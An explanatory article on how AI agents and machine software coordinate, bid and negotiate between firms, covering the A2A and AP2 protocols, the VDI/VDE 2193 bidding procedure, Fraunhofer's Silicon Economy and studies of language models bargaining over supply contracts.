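# Algorithmic coordination among AI services without human involvement

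## What it means for AI services to coordinate without people

In algorithmic coordination, AI services working for different people or firms fit their decisions together without a person approving each step. The services may order stock, bid for a job, set a price or agree a contract, and the other party may also be software. People still choose each service's purpose and spending limit.

In a traditional supermarket chain, a planner compares the freezer stock with last year's sales and decides to order 500 cases of frozen raspberries. A buyer then phones a few suppliers and haggles. At the food processor that wins the order, a sales manager decides whether to accept the price, a production planner picks the packing line and the day, and a purchasing clerk orders fruit and cartons from the processor's own suppliers. A dispatcher books a refrigerated truck. When the goods arrive, someone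 in accounts checks the invoice against the delivery and pays.

Software can now make each of these decisions. A forecasting program can set the quantity, a negotiating agent can settle the price, and packing lines can bid for the job. Mastercard (2026), announcing a payment service for such software, gave a hypothetical example of the last stage, in which a logistics agent pays for freight, reserves a loading bay, buys temperature-monitoring data for the trip and settles the warehouse's fees as the shipment moves. Purchases between firms are a plausible place to start using it. Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has argued that such purchases may suit agents because they tend to follow explicit rules, according to PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026). For the raspberry order, these rules might be a list of approved suppliers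 and a price ceiling.

An AI service is software that uses AI to perform a task for a client, who may be a person, a firm or another AI service. The forecasting program is an AI service that gives the planner a number when she asks for it. An agent is an AI service that chooses its own actions towards a goal on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The negotiating software is an agent because it chooses its own offers, and its principal is the supermarket chain.

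The fruit grower, the carton maker, the processor, the carrier and the supermarket chain, together with the services they use, form a value-added network, a set of firms and services that each add something to a product before it reaches the customer. (The term also has an older, different meaning in business computing, where it refers to a commercial data service that carries purchase orders and invoices between firms' computers.) Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Creating Value from Data*, a booklet from a German AI platform, attributes such networks to a shift from rigid value chains, in which each firm had a fixed place, to more flexible and automated collaboration.

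### Protocol, strategy and objective

Suppose the chain's agent and the processor's agent exchange written offers. They take turns, each may make up to five offers, and a reply of "accept" binds both firms. These rules are the protocol, which sets the messages or offers an agent may send, their order, and when they bind. A strategy is an agent's rule for choosing among the allowed moves, such as opening 20% below the last price paid and conceding a little each round. The objective is the quantity that people tell or train the agent to improve, such as the cost per case. An agent that follows the protocol can still bargain badly because its strategy is poor, or get a low price for berries that arrive thawed because its objective covers only price.

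Systems differ in their level of specification, meaning how much people decide in advance. At the tightest level, people set the parameters, which are the actual numbers. They might specify that the program orders 500 cases when stock falls below 300, and the program only carries this out. At the strategy level, people write the rule and leave the numbers to the software. The rule might be to order enough to cover expected sales until the next delivery plus a safety margin, with the software estimating both.

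At the protocol level, people set the rules of exchange and the objective, and the agent chooses its own strategy. For example, it can make five offers and should get a low price, but it decides what to offer first. At the objective level, people state only what they want, such as full freezers at the lowest yearly cost. The agent finds the suppliers and chooses whether to run an auction, haggle or sign a contract for the year, so the protocol is also up to the agent and whoever it deals with.

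The level of specification does not measure how capable the software is, since a poor chatbot can be given only an objective while a very good forecasting model works at the strategy level. Real products also straddle the levels. Fraunhofer IML's *SKALA* presents SiMBA, a pricing tool for logistics firms that automatically adjusts prices to capacity and market conditions within rules each firm can define. It seems closest to the strategy level, though that depends on how much the firm's rules leave open. Supply chain research has no settled scale for this. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, 2026) criticises existing classifications for sorting systems into a few discrete classes of autonomy, an objection that also applies to a four-step scale.

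### A sale in numbers

Suppose a case of raspberries costs the seller 60 to supply and is worth 100 to the buyer. At a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p, so together they gain 40 whatever the price. This 40 is the surplus, the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, and the price only determines how they split it. At a price of 70, the seller gets 10 and the buyer gets 30.

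Only the seller knows that the cost is 60, only the buyer knows that the value is 100, and each has a reason to misstate their figure. A seller who persuades the buyer that the cost is 85 can hope for a price above 85. But if the seller holds out for 85 and the buyer won't pay more than 75, the talks fail and they lose the 40 they could have gained together, even though any price between 60 and 100 would have left both better off.

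In a simple protocol, both sides write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two; otherwise they do not trade. If both are honest, the seller writes 60 and the buyer writes 100, so they trade at 80. But honesty is not stable, because a seller who expects the buyer to write 100 can raise its gain from 20 to 40 by writing 100 too.

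Both writing 80 is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. A seller who asks for more loses the sale, and one who asks for less only lowers the price. Likewise, a buyer who offers less loses the purchase, and one who offers more only raises the price. Both writing 65 is also an equilibrium, with a gain of 5 for the seller and 35 for the buyer. A less obvious equilibrium is the seller writing 110 and the buyer writing 50, where no trade happens. For either party to make the trade happen by changing only its own price, the buyer would have to pay at least 110 for goods worth 100, or the seller would have to accept at most 50 for goods that cost 60.

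Two agents can reach an equilibrium that leaves their principals with nothing. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each agent expects the other to do, and the protocol and the two objectives don't determine those expectations.

### One side, both sides, or a coordinator

In the simplest arrangement, only one side is automated, as when Walmart's negotiating software deals with human suppliers. A person who receives a strange offer can ask what it means or call the firm. When both sides are automated, the agent that receives a strange offer may just accept it.

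Firms can also automate both sides and put a coordinator in the middle, such as an auctioneer, a market platform or a supervising agent. Bidding systems that assign jobs to factory machines often work this way. *Multi-agent architecture for supply chain management* (2008) describes an early design for a whole supply chain. The main customer sets targets for quantity, cost and delay. A mediator agent is responsible for meeting them, working through a negotiator agent at each tier of suppliers. These agents act only when something disturbs the plan. The rest of the time, information passes only between the partner firms.

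Het Mehta, a software engineer at Cisco, uses the example of a retailer to explain why agents might need a coordinator. An agent in each store chooses how the store's data travels over the company network. On a busy day, hundreds of agents switch to the healthiest route at once and clog it, though each decision was sensible on its own. Mehta expects firms to begin with agents that communicate only through a central arbiter, then let trusted agents communicate directly where little is at stake, and open up the whole network last. This is his forecast, not a test result. A coordinator also has drawbacks, since it may need information that the parties would rather keep private, and its failure affects all of them.

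### The Silicon Economy

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Material Flow and Logistics (Fraunhofer IML) in Dortmund, Germany, have tried to plan for this kind of coordination across an entire industry. In 2019, Fraunhofer IML began promoting what it calls the Silicon Economy. Its *Logistics proclaims the Silicon Economy* describes an open digital infrastructure for "automated negotiation, scheduling and control" of flows of goods. Firms of any size could use it to run their business automatically, from ordering to transport and invoicing. Containers and pallets would negotiate for themselves, find their way to the recipient and trigger payment.

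The plan divides the work among separate brokers. One handles data from connected devices, another handles trading and booking over a blockchain (a shared record that is hard for any single firm to alter unnoticed), and a third organises the movement of the goods. Software would also negotiate and conclude smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms once their conditions are met. Fraunhofer IML describes the resulting payments as following from if-then statements. In the raspberry order, a sensor on the pallet might report that the fruit arrived on time and still frozen, and the contract would then release the money. The software has no choice to make under such a payment rule, but the vision also includes pallets that bargain over their own routes, which would give the software much more discretion.

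Work on the programme began in May 2020, and public funding ended in late 2024, after the German transport ministry had spent about 35 million euros. Fraunhofer IML's *Silicon Economy*, a look back at the programme, counts more than 150 researchers and more than 20 development projects. The components it lists include digital consignment notes, AI estimates of arrival times, connected devices and transport robots. Automated coordination could usefully build on these, but none of them is an agent that bargains with another firm's agent. The institute believes it had achieved its main goal, a decentralised platform economy, by 2021, when four logistics companies set up a foundation to share open-source software. That is a generous reading, because the closing study by the institute and the consulting firm Deloitte still called for common data standards and for evidence that taking part pays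 off for companies.

Two related projects give a sense of how much work remains. Maximilian Austerjost, who managed the institute's follow-up project SKALA, said 38% of companies still worked with paper processes. Legal work was also needed before machines could contract with each other, and Fraunhofer IML's *Industry 4.0 legal testbed* produced model clauses and contracts for automated negotiations.

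### How agents find, message and pay each other

Much of the infrastructure has since come from elsewhere. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The first stable version followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains how the protocol works.

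Say the food processor's agent needs a truck. It fetches a small file, the agent card, from a standard address on the carrier's website. The card lists the name of the carrier's agent, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The processor's agent then sends a message with the job. The carrier's agent can answer at once or open a task with its own identifier and a state, such as "submitted" or "working". If the carrier's agent needs to know the height of the pallets, the task pauses until it gets that information. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and the carrier's agent returns any output, such as a booking confirmation, as an "artifact".

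The processor's agent sees the card, the messages, and the task's state and results, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. A2A therefore standardises the exchange but not each agent's strategy. It is also only part of a bargaining protocol, because it does not specify how many offers each side gets or when an offer binds. Firms that want to bargain through A2A have to agree on those rules separately.

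Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in fields including supply chains, finance and insurance, but an organisation can support A2A without using it heavily. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body, in August 2026. The most detailed example in Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) was Huawei's phone assistant handing tasks to agents inside apps, which is quite different from two firms' agents agreeing a supply contract. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported in October that Meta, the software company Sierra, Walmart and others are developing another standard, for how personal agents deal with businesses.

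A seller also needs to know that the agent has permission to spend. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which works alongside A2A, handles this with mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, includes a mode for when no human is present. The user approves constraints in advance. The agent later assembles a purchase and signs it with its own key. Before completing the sale, the merchant must check the purchase against every constraint, using deterministic code rather than a language model. Such constraints are a guardrail, a fixed limit outside the agent that blocks certain actions.

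Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines also enforces spending limits that the firm sets. Mastercard designed it for very frequent and very small payments, some worth a fraction of a cent, which no person could sensibly approve one by one. The limits cap what a bad decision can cost, but an agent can stay within its budget and still pay 99 for raspberries it could have bought for 70.

Delegating authority is harder when more agents are involved. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not yet cover how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another. The supermarket chain can authorise its own agent to buy raspberries, but the specification provides no way for that agent to pass on its authority if it hires a second agent to do the buying.

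## Factory machines that bid for production jobs

A2A leaves firms to agree among themselves when an offer binds. For factory machines, two German engineering associations, VDI and VDE, had published rules on this by January 2020. Their guideline, VDI/VDE 2193, defines a common message format and a bidding procedure. Software acting for a half-finished part can request bids for the next production step, and machines that can do the work can submit them.

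*Language for I4.0 components* (VDI/VDE, 2020), the part of the guideline that covers bidding, aims for "legally binding value chains" across companies, with no central control over who does which task. ("I4.0" is short for Industry 4.0, a German label for networked manufacturing.) Factories typically use a central planning program instead, which is harder to run across firms that want to keep their order books private.

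### The asset administration shell

Before a machine can bid, other software needs a description of what the machine does. The asset administration shell is a standardised digital representation of an asset, meaning anything of value to an organisation, such as a machine, a workpiece or a software licence. It consists of submodels, each covering one aspect of the asset. In the milling machine example from *Digital twin and the asset administration shell* (Zhang, Ellwein and colleagues, 2024), one submodel holds the manufacturer and serial number, another the parts list, and others the 3D and simulation models. Entries can carry identifiers from a shared dictionary, so that another firm's software reads "drilling depth" the same way.

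Shells come in three types. A passive shell is a file that engineers exchange, and it doesn't change while the machine runs. A reactive shell sits on a server and answers queries, such as another program's request for the milling machine's current spindle speed. A proactive shell can also start exchanges with other shells and make decisions, as bidding requires. The pallets that negotiate for themselves in the Silicon Economy vision would need something similar. Zhang and colleagues point out that the proactive type still lacks a full specification.

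A proactive shell is therefore an agent, though it may choose its offers with a short formula. When a machine "bids", its shell makes the offer.

### From call to confirmation

The most detailed public account of an exchange is OvGU/IFAT's *Specification Testbed „AAS networked“* (2019), which describes a testbed at the University of Magdeburg. In its example, the service requester is a shell that needs a hole drilled, and the service providers are the shells of the drilling machines.

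The requester opens with a call for proposals. Every message has a frame, which gives the sender, the type of message, a conversation number and, where needed, a deadline for replies. The body of the call specifies the job, for instance a hole 5 mm wide and 50 mm deep, and where and when the requester needs it. The provider adds the price in its proposal.

Each provider then replies "not understood" if its shell doesn't recognize the service. If the shell recognizes drilling but the machine can't drill that deep, the provider refuses. Otherwise it calculates a price and a finishing time and sends a proposal. Under a clause in the guideline, a provider may also stay silent.

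The requester collects replies until the time limit, which is one minute in the Magdeburg testbed. It then sends an acceptance to the provider with the best proposal and rejections to the others. If it receives no valid proposal, it issues the call again. The winning machine drills the hole, and its shell confirms that the work is done. The guideline also contains an iterative version of the procedure and rules for cancelling.

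A proposal binds the provider while it waits for an answer, so the requester knows the machine is still free when it accepts an offer. This has a drawback when many requesters compete for the same machines.

### Where the procedure comes from

VDI/VDE based the procedure on the contract net protocol, which Smith designed for networks of computers working on one problem (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). In Smith's simulated example, sensors and processors scattered over a large area map vehicle traffic. A processor that needs data becomes a "manager" and announces the task, stating who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. A sensor compares the announcements it receives and sends a bid to the nearest manager. The manager awards contracts to a set of sensors that covers its area, and these contractors report their results. A contractor can also split up its task and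 announce the pieces, which makes it a manager too.

The messages closely match those of the factory procedure, but the bidders' incentives differ. Smith's computers cooperate, and none earns anything from a contract. A sensor has no reason to misstate its position, because winning a task it is badly placed for would only spoil the shared map. VDI/VDE intends its procedure for machines that may belong to legally independent organisations. The owner of a drilling machine earns money from each job and can therefore gain from a bid that makes the machine look better than it is.

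### Three bids for a drilled hole

Suppose a metal bracket needs the 5 mm hole, and each minute of waiting costs the bracket's owner 10 cents because an assembly line is standing by. The bracket's shell adds the cost of waiting to the price and accepts the lowest total:

score = price + 0.10 × minutes until the hole is finished

Three machines send proposals.

| Machine | Price | Stated finishing time | Cost of waiting | Score |
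|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €5.00 | 60 minutes | €6.00 | €11.00 |
| B | €7.00 | 30 minutes | €3.00 | €10.00 |
| C | €9.00 | 20 minutes | €2.00 | €11.00 |

Machine B wins, although A is cheaper and C is faster. If A's shell states 40 minutes when the machine still needs 60, A's score drops to 5 + 4 = 9 and it gets the job. The hole is ready after an hour, so the bracket's owner bears 5 + 6 = 11 euros, one euro more than with B. B may be busy with another job by the time the delay is discovered, because its shell received a rejection and released the machine.

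Suppose that drilling the hole costs A's owner €4 and B's owner €6. With accurate bids A earns nothing, because it would have to charge less than its owner's €4 cost to beat B's score of 10 while stating the true 60 minutes. With the false finishing time, A's owner makes a €1 profit. The bracket's owner loses €1 and B's owner misses out on a €1 profit, so the three firms together are €1 worse off.

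Every message in this exchange follows the protocol. The false time could be an honest mistake, since A's schedule might be out of date or its drill might be worn. Better forecasting software would reduce such mistakes, but it would not give A's owner a reason to report the forecast accurately.

A contract could discourage false times by setting a penalty of 10 cents for each minute of delay. A's owner would then pay back €2 and keep €3, losing €1 on a job that cost €4. The penalty requires a reliable record of when the work finished, but in this procedure the provider's own shell supplies the confirmation. Some auction rules are designed to make truthful bids the most profitable, but they guarantee this only under certain conditions.

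### What the testbeds demonstrated

The Magdeburg testbed kept a requester and a provider running around the clock on a public server. Other projects could connect their own shells and test whether they could complete a round of bidding. The server checked the form of messages strictly, so a call that left out the drilling depth would produce an error. Only two shells ran on it at first, neither had a physical machine behind it, and drilling was the only service. The testbed was useful for checking compatibility, but it could not show whether bidding leads to better production schedules.

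A later German project, VWS4LS, applied the idea to wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect a vehicle's electrical parts. It had ten partners along the supply chain and a budget of about 11 million euros. ARENA2036's *Asset Administration Shell for the Wire Harness* outlines a concept in which harnesses, machines and control stations negotiate autonomously.

Neudecker and Stolze (2024) presented the bidding in *Automatisierten Verhandlungsverfahren in der Produktion* at the project's closing event. A half-finished harness needs seven steps, including cutting, crimping and twisting. One machine can do all seven, another can do five, and two specialised machines can do one each. Three of the four make offers and one refuses. The harness's shell works out which production routes the offers allow, rates the routes by a measure such as time or cost, then accepts two offers and rejects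 the third.

Choosing offers for a harness is harder than for the bracket, whose shell can score each offer separately, because a harness needs a set of offers that together cover every step. Even three bidders for each of the seven steps would give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible routes. The bidding also stayed inside one company. A firm that owns all the machines gains nothing when one of them wins a job with a false finishing time, so the project did not test the guideline's legally binding deals between firms.

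### Hundreds of machines

*Analysis of Asset Administration Shell-based Negotiation Processes for Scaling Applications* (Dietrich, Lechler and Verl, University of Stuttgart, February 2026) simulates a whole factory bidding at once, which prototypes with a handful of shells can't show. The simulations started with one provider and doubled the number until they reached 256, always with twice as many requesters, and ran ten times at each size. Each provider offered between one and three of five kinds of service, and each requester wanted one. A job took 20 seconds on average, and the reply window was five seconds. Requesters sent each call only to providers of the right service and took the cheapest offer within their budget. Providers handled calls in the order they arrived.

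Adding providers helped at first. Going from one provider to eight raised the share of requests that were matched from almost none to nearly all. The average cost of a completed job also fell, from more than 9.5 units to about 8, as requesters had more offers to choose from.

But bidding slowed down as the number of providers grew. With up to eight providers, a requester needed about one call to get its job done, and with 128 it needed four. The largest runs took up to 360 seconds, while the researchers would expect about 30 seconds from job and reply times alone. Part of the delay came from the experimental setup, because the 512 requesters ran on a single virtual machine and took up to 90 seconds to start. Dietrich and colleagues judge this effect significant but too small to change the trend.

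They also describe the growth in messages per shell as exponential, which is probably too strong. The number of machines doubles at each step along their chart's axis, so even linear growth would curve upwards like an exponential. The setup suggests that messages grow with the square of the number of machines, which is slower than exponential growth but still enough to strain a network. A provider offers two of the five services on average, so a call reaches about 40% of providers. One round of calls therefore means about 200 deliveries with 16 providers and 32 requesters, and about 52,000 with 256 providers and 512 requesters. Sixteen times as many machines produce 256 times as much traffic, before counting replies and repeated calls.

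Binding offers probably add to the delay. In the simulation, a machine with an open offer can't make another until the five seconds are up. Several machines can therefore have offers open to the same requester, which needs only one of them, while other requesters find no machine free and have to call again. Smith noted in 1980 that allowing only one open bid at a time stops a computer from winning more work than it can handle, but leaves it idle while it waits for an answer. Smith chose to allow several open bids and let winners queue the extra jobs. Queueing is harder for a drilling machine that has promised each customer a finishing time.

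Dietrich and colleagues recommend that providers stop answering calls one by one. A provider could collect the calls that arrive during the reply window and make its offer to the one that suits it best. They also suggest dividing large networks into zones, or adding "supernodes" that handle messages for a group of machines and match calls with offers across zones. Supernodes would bring back some of the central coordination that the guideline was meant to avoid.

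In November, Dietrich, Ellwein and colleagues tried two of these ideas, as described in *Decentralized Multi-Stage Service Negotiation in Value Networks with Proactive AAS* (2026). Their demonstration treated a warehouse, a manufacturer, an engraver and an assembler as separate companies making a customised pocket tool, with timers in place of the physical work. When providers answered calls in order of arrival, completing all the feasible steps for five products took 547.8 seconds. When providers collected calls and served the request closest to their own quality level first, it took 487.7 seconds, about 11% less.

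The team also put the providers in a zone of their own, with a proxy passing messages in and out. The run with this setup took 548.0 seconds, so the proxy caused almost no delay, but it only forwarded messages and did not reduce their number. The demonstration had four providing companies, which made it far smaller than the networks in which the February analysis had found trouble. The team lists a systematic test at scale as future work.

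### Whether to bid, and at what price

The guideline specifies which messages a shell may send and lets each owner decide how the shell chooses among them. OvGU/IFAT places these decisions in "private black boxes" and argues that they belong to competition between firms, not to a standard. This division is sensible because few firms would adopt a standard that dictated their prices. Two machines can therefore both comply fully and still bid very differently for the same job.

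Drilling the hole costs machine B's owner €6. If the machine would otherwise stand idle, any price above €6 brings a profit. But if there is a 50% chance that a job with a profit of €3 will turn up for the same half hour, taking the bracket means giving up an expected €1.50, so B should bid at least €7.50. At that price its score is 10.50, which still beats A and C. B could bid up to €7.99 and win, but its shell doesn't have access to the other two bids, so it has to estimate how far it can raise the price before it loses the job. The guideline has no rule for making that estimate or for arriving at the 50%.

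Grunau and Wisniewski, in *Analyse von Entscheidungsprozessen beim VDI/VDE 2193 Bieterverfahren*, show how developers can fill the gap. In their example, a finished product requests a storage place in a warehouse. One program handles the messages for both sides but makes no decisions. A separate routine checks whether the warehouse has a free place and sets the price according to how full it is. Another program chooses among the offers by time, price or effort. People set this criterion in advance, for instance when the customer buys the product.

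The guideline sets the protocol, and the owners set the objective, such as the 10 cents a minute in the bracket's score. The people who built these systems also set the strategy. The warehouse's software calculates a price, but only by a rule that someone wrote for it. The February simulation left even less open, because the researchers drew each provider's price at random before the run and kept it fixed throughout.

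The guideline doesn't require such simple rules. An owner could replace the pricing formula with a learning program or a language model, which would choose its own strategy within the protocol. The other bidders could not directly detect the change, because the new software would send the same types of message as the formula.

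## Language models that negotiate supply contracts

Large firms normally negotiate only with their main suppliers, the roughly 20% that receive about 80% of the firms' spending. The rest get a standard contract to accept or refuse. Walmart has been bargaining with some of these smaller suppliers through a chatbot from Pactum, a company that automates negotiations.

People make many decisions before the chatbot starts negotiating. *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, by Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how a firm's staff choose which suppliers to approach and define acceptable trade-offs, such as earlier payment in exchange for a discount. According to Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, the client also sets targets for price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, and limits that the software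 may not cross. The chatbot asks the supplier questions to learn its preferences, then looks for the package of terms worth most to the client that still gives the supplier a satisfactory deal.

Trade-offs between contract terms can increase the surplus. Suppose a supplier expects $100,000 from the buyer and borrows at 12% a year, while the buyer can borrow at 4%. Paying three months earlier saves the supplier about $3,000 in interest and costs the buyer about $1,000. If the supplier gives a $2,000 discount in return, each side is about $1,000 better off, a gain they could not have produced by negotiating the price alone.

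The chatbot chooses what to offer within the limits people set. Martin Rand, Pactum's co-founder, told Kahn that the system tries different tactics and improves with each negotiation. MIT Sloan Management Review describes the outcomes of such tools as deterministic, which is meant to rule out surprises. Both descriptions can be true if the software is learning which permitted offers work best. That would put it somewhere between the strategy level and the protocol level, because people set the boundaries and trade-offs but not every move.

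The reported savings vary with who reports them. Rand said in 2021 that a large customer such as Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each deal. Two years later, Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported that Pactum, the vendor, gave an average saving of 3% for Walmart. Van Hoek and Lacity, who are outside the company, put Walmart's average savings at 7% to 10%. These figures may cover different contracts, and none is compared with results from similar suppliers who negotiated with a person. Even a mediocre negotiator might save something on a standard contract that nobody had ever renegotiated.

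Many suppliers seem to have liked the arrangement. In follow-up surveys cited by MIT Sloan Management Review, 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer and 67% found the system easy to use. Fox Business, citing Bloomberg, reported that about 75% preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator.

Walmart's suppliers were people, so it automated only one side of the negotiations, and the savings are weak evidence of how two agents would bargain with each other. Some firms expect both sides to use agents. In 2023, Steve Maucieri, chief executive of the US company Genuine Cable Group, was preparing a chatbot to negotiate with its suppliers and expected its customers to use chatbots to negotiate with the company.

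### How alternating offers split a surplus

Economists' standard model of haggling comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They can go on for as long as they like, but they lose something by waiting.

In the most common version, a number between 0 and 1 measures each player's patience. With a patience of 0.9, a gain agreed one round later is worth 90% as much. In the raspberry example, the supermarket chain might lose sales during a delay because its freezers are empty, and the food processor might pay rent for cold storage.

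Let d1 be the patience of the first proposer and d2 the patience of the other player. Suppose player 1 keeps a share x whenever it proposes, and player 2 keeps a share y whenever it proposes. If player 2 rejects an offer, it can keep y in the next round, which is worth d2 × y today. Player 1 has no reason to offer more than that, and player 2 has no reason to take less:

1 − x = d2 × y

The same reasoning applies when player 2 proposes:

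1 − y = d1 × x

Putting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

If both players have a patience of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53, of the surplus. If the other player's patience is only 0.8, the first proposer gets 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71. In the raspberry example, the surplus is 40 a case and the processor's cost is 60, so a processor that makes the first offer would sell at about 81 against the more patient buyer and about 89 against the less patient one. Patience matters more here than going first, since a first proposer with a patience of 0.8 who faces a player with 0.9 gets only about 0.36.

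In this equilibrium, player 2 accepts the first offer because both players can work out what would happen after a rejection. This requires each player to know the size of the pie and the other's patience. When one side has private information, rejecting an offer can convey it, and some delay may be worthwhile.

### Nine models and a hidden demand forecast

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested language models on this harder problem. A buyer and a seller negotiate a contract for a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make and retails at 60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers, with short written messages, for at most ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal.

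A buyer with high demand may gain by pretending that demand is low. If both sides choose the best quantity, the contract creates a surplus of about 2,160 when demand is high and about 960 when it is low. If a patient seller can take 87% of the surplus it believes exists, an honest buyer with high demand keeps about 280. By pretending that demand is low, the same buyer gets 40 units for about 2,036, sells them all for 2,400 and keeps about 364. With an equal split, the buyer would earn more by being honest, about 1,080 instead of 720. Whether the buyer should bluff therefore depends on how much of the surplus the seller can claim, which depends on patience.

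As a benchmark, Liang and Xu used a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side updates its beliefs about the other from the offers it sees. When the seller opens, it proposes a contract that suits a buyer with high demand. A high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. When the buyer opens, the deal closes in the first round. Negotiations in this equilibrium last 1.25 rounds on average.

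The nine models were a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. All are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Liang and Xu gave them the profit formulas, the costs and both sides' patience, but no advice on what to offer. The study had 9,840 negotiations in total. In the core 2,160, each model bargained against a copy of itself under different combinations of demand, patience and first proposer.

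The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the core negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available surplus, before counting the cost of delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average. Once the cost of those rounds is deducted at the patience levels in the prompts, they kept 66.2% of the surplus, against 96.4% for the benchmark. Two models can exchange offers in seconds, so a firm would lose that much only if each round cost it 10% or more of the deal, for instance because a manager had to review every offer. Liang and Xu treat the 66.2% figure as a stress test.

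Opening offers explain part of the delay. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between high and low demand. That is a reasonable guess at the average buyer's demand, but no buyer in the experiment wanted 60 units, so talks had to continue. Buyers who went first generally asked for amounts close to their real needs. The models sometimes bluffed, far more often when they had high demand. They bluffed least when the buyer was impatient, even though the benchmark gives the strongest reason to bluff in that case.

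More capable models created more value but took longer to negotiate. Flagship models captured 98.9% of the surplus in 3.25 rounds, while baseline models captured 91.0% in 2.75. The gap in reliability was much larger. Liang and Xu found that baseline models accepted contracts with a negative expected profit in 19.2% of cases, even though their prompts prohibited this, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for flagships.

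The baseline average combines very different rates: 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, and only 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini-2.5-Flash and all six stronger models can reason step by step before answering, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B can't. That may explain the difference, though these two are also the oldest models, and the experiment can't separate the effect of age from that of reasoning. Buyers made most of the mistakes. They have to estimate revenue from uncertain demand, while sellers only have to check that the payment covers 30 per unit.

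Elsewhere in the programme, flagship models from different providers negotiated with each other 1,440 times, and three of the resulting contracts lost money for one party. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three. The 720 flagship negotiations without a failure are therefore a good result, but they do not prove that flagship models never fail.

### Why the stronger model doesn't always get more

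When each model bargained with its own copy, the buyer's share of the surplus depended heavily on the provider.

| Provider | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 37.9% | GPT-5-mini: 41.9% | GPT-4o-mini: 39.8% | 39.9% |
| Google | Gemini-3-Pro: 53.9% | Gemini-3-Flash: 51.4% | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 44.3% | 49.9% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91.4% | Qwen3-32B: 66.8% | Qwen2.5-14B: 52.7% | 70.3% |

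Qwen3-Max got a 91.4% share as the buyer against a copy of itself, and matches between models from different providers suggest that this was mostly because it is a weak seller rather than a strong buyer. As a buyer, it got 61.2% against Gemini-3-Pro and about 59% against GPT-5.2. As a seller, it kept an average of 27.3%, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.2 and 47.9% for Gemini-3-Pro.

Liang and Xu looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus and referred directly to which side was more patient. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering its costs. Qwen3-Max, when selling, tended to respond by asking for its cost plus a margin. A seller who does this can choose an efficient quantity and still give away most of the profit, because a margin over cost does not depend on what the goods are worth to the buyer.

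Capability therefore helps most with choosing the quantity, since each level of demand has a best quantity and better models find it more often. How to split the gain has no right answer, and being good at reasoning can even be a disadvantage. Suppose a crude selling program charges 95 for each case of raspberries and never changes its price. A capable buyer that recognises this will pay 95, since a gain of 5 is better than nothing. The crude program gets 35 of the total gain of 40 because it can't lower its price.

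Within one provider's family, the stronger model did get more. Liang and Xu tested GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini as both buyers and sellers. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, they got 52.3% and 41.9% respectively. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out longer and earned $931 on average, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini. This agrees with the result of Project Deal, a market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings.

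Liang and Xu go further and argue that a provider's bargaining style can outweigh capability. Their evidence for this is thinner, since they matched only flagships across providers and never paired Qwen3-Max with a clearly weaker model from another company. They did show that flagships with similar efficiency can get very different shares, and that a model's results against itself poorly predict its results against others.

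All of the models also moved the split towards the middle. When the seller was far more patient, buyers got 40.2%, compared with a benchmark of about 13%. When the buyer was far more patient, buyers got 70.9%, compared with a benchmark of about 91%. A firm in a strong position may therefore get less from its agent than theory suggests, and a firm in a weak position may get more.

### Choosing how patient an agent should be

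When people bargain for themselves, their patience reflects how much they lose by waiting. A firm that delegates the bargaining can give its agent a different level of patience. For example, a supermarket chain with nearly empty freezers could tell its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. In Rubinstein's model, when the processor makes the first offer, the buyer gets about 19 of the 40 if both sides treat its patience as 0.9, but about 11 if they treat it as 0.8.

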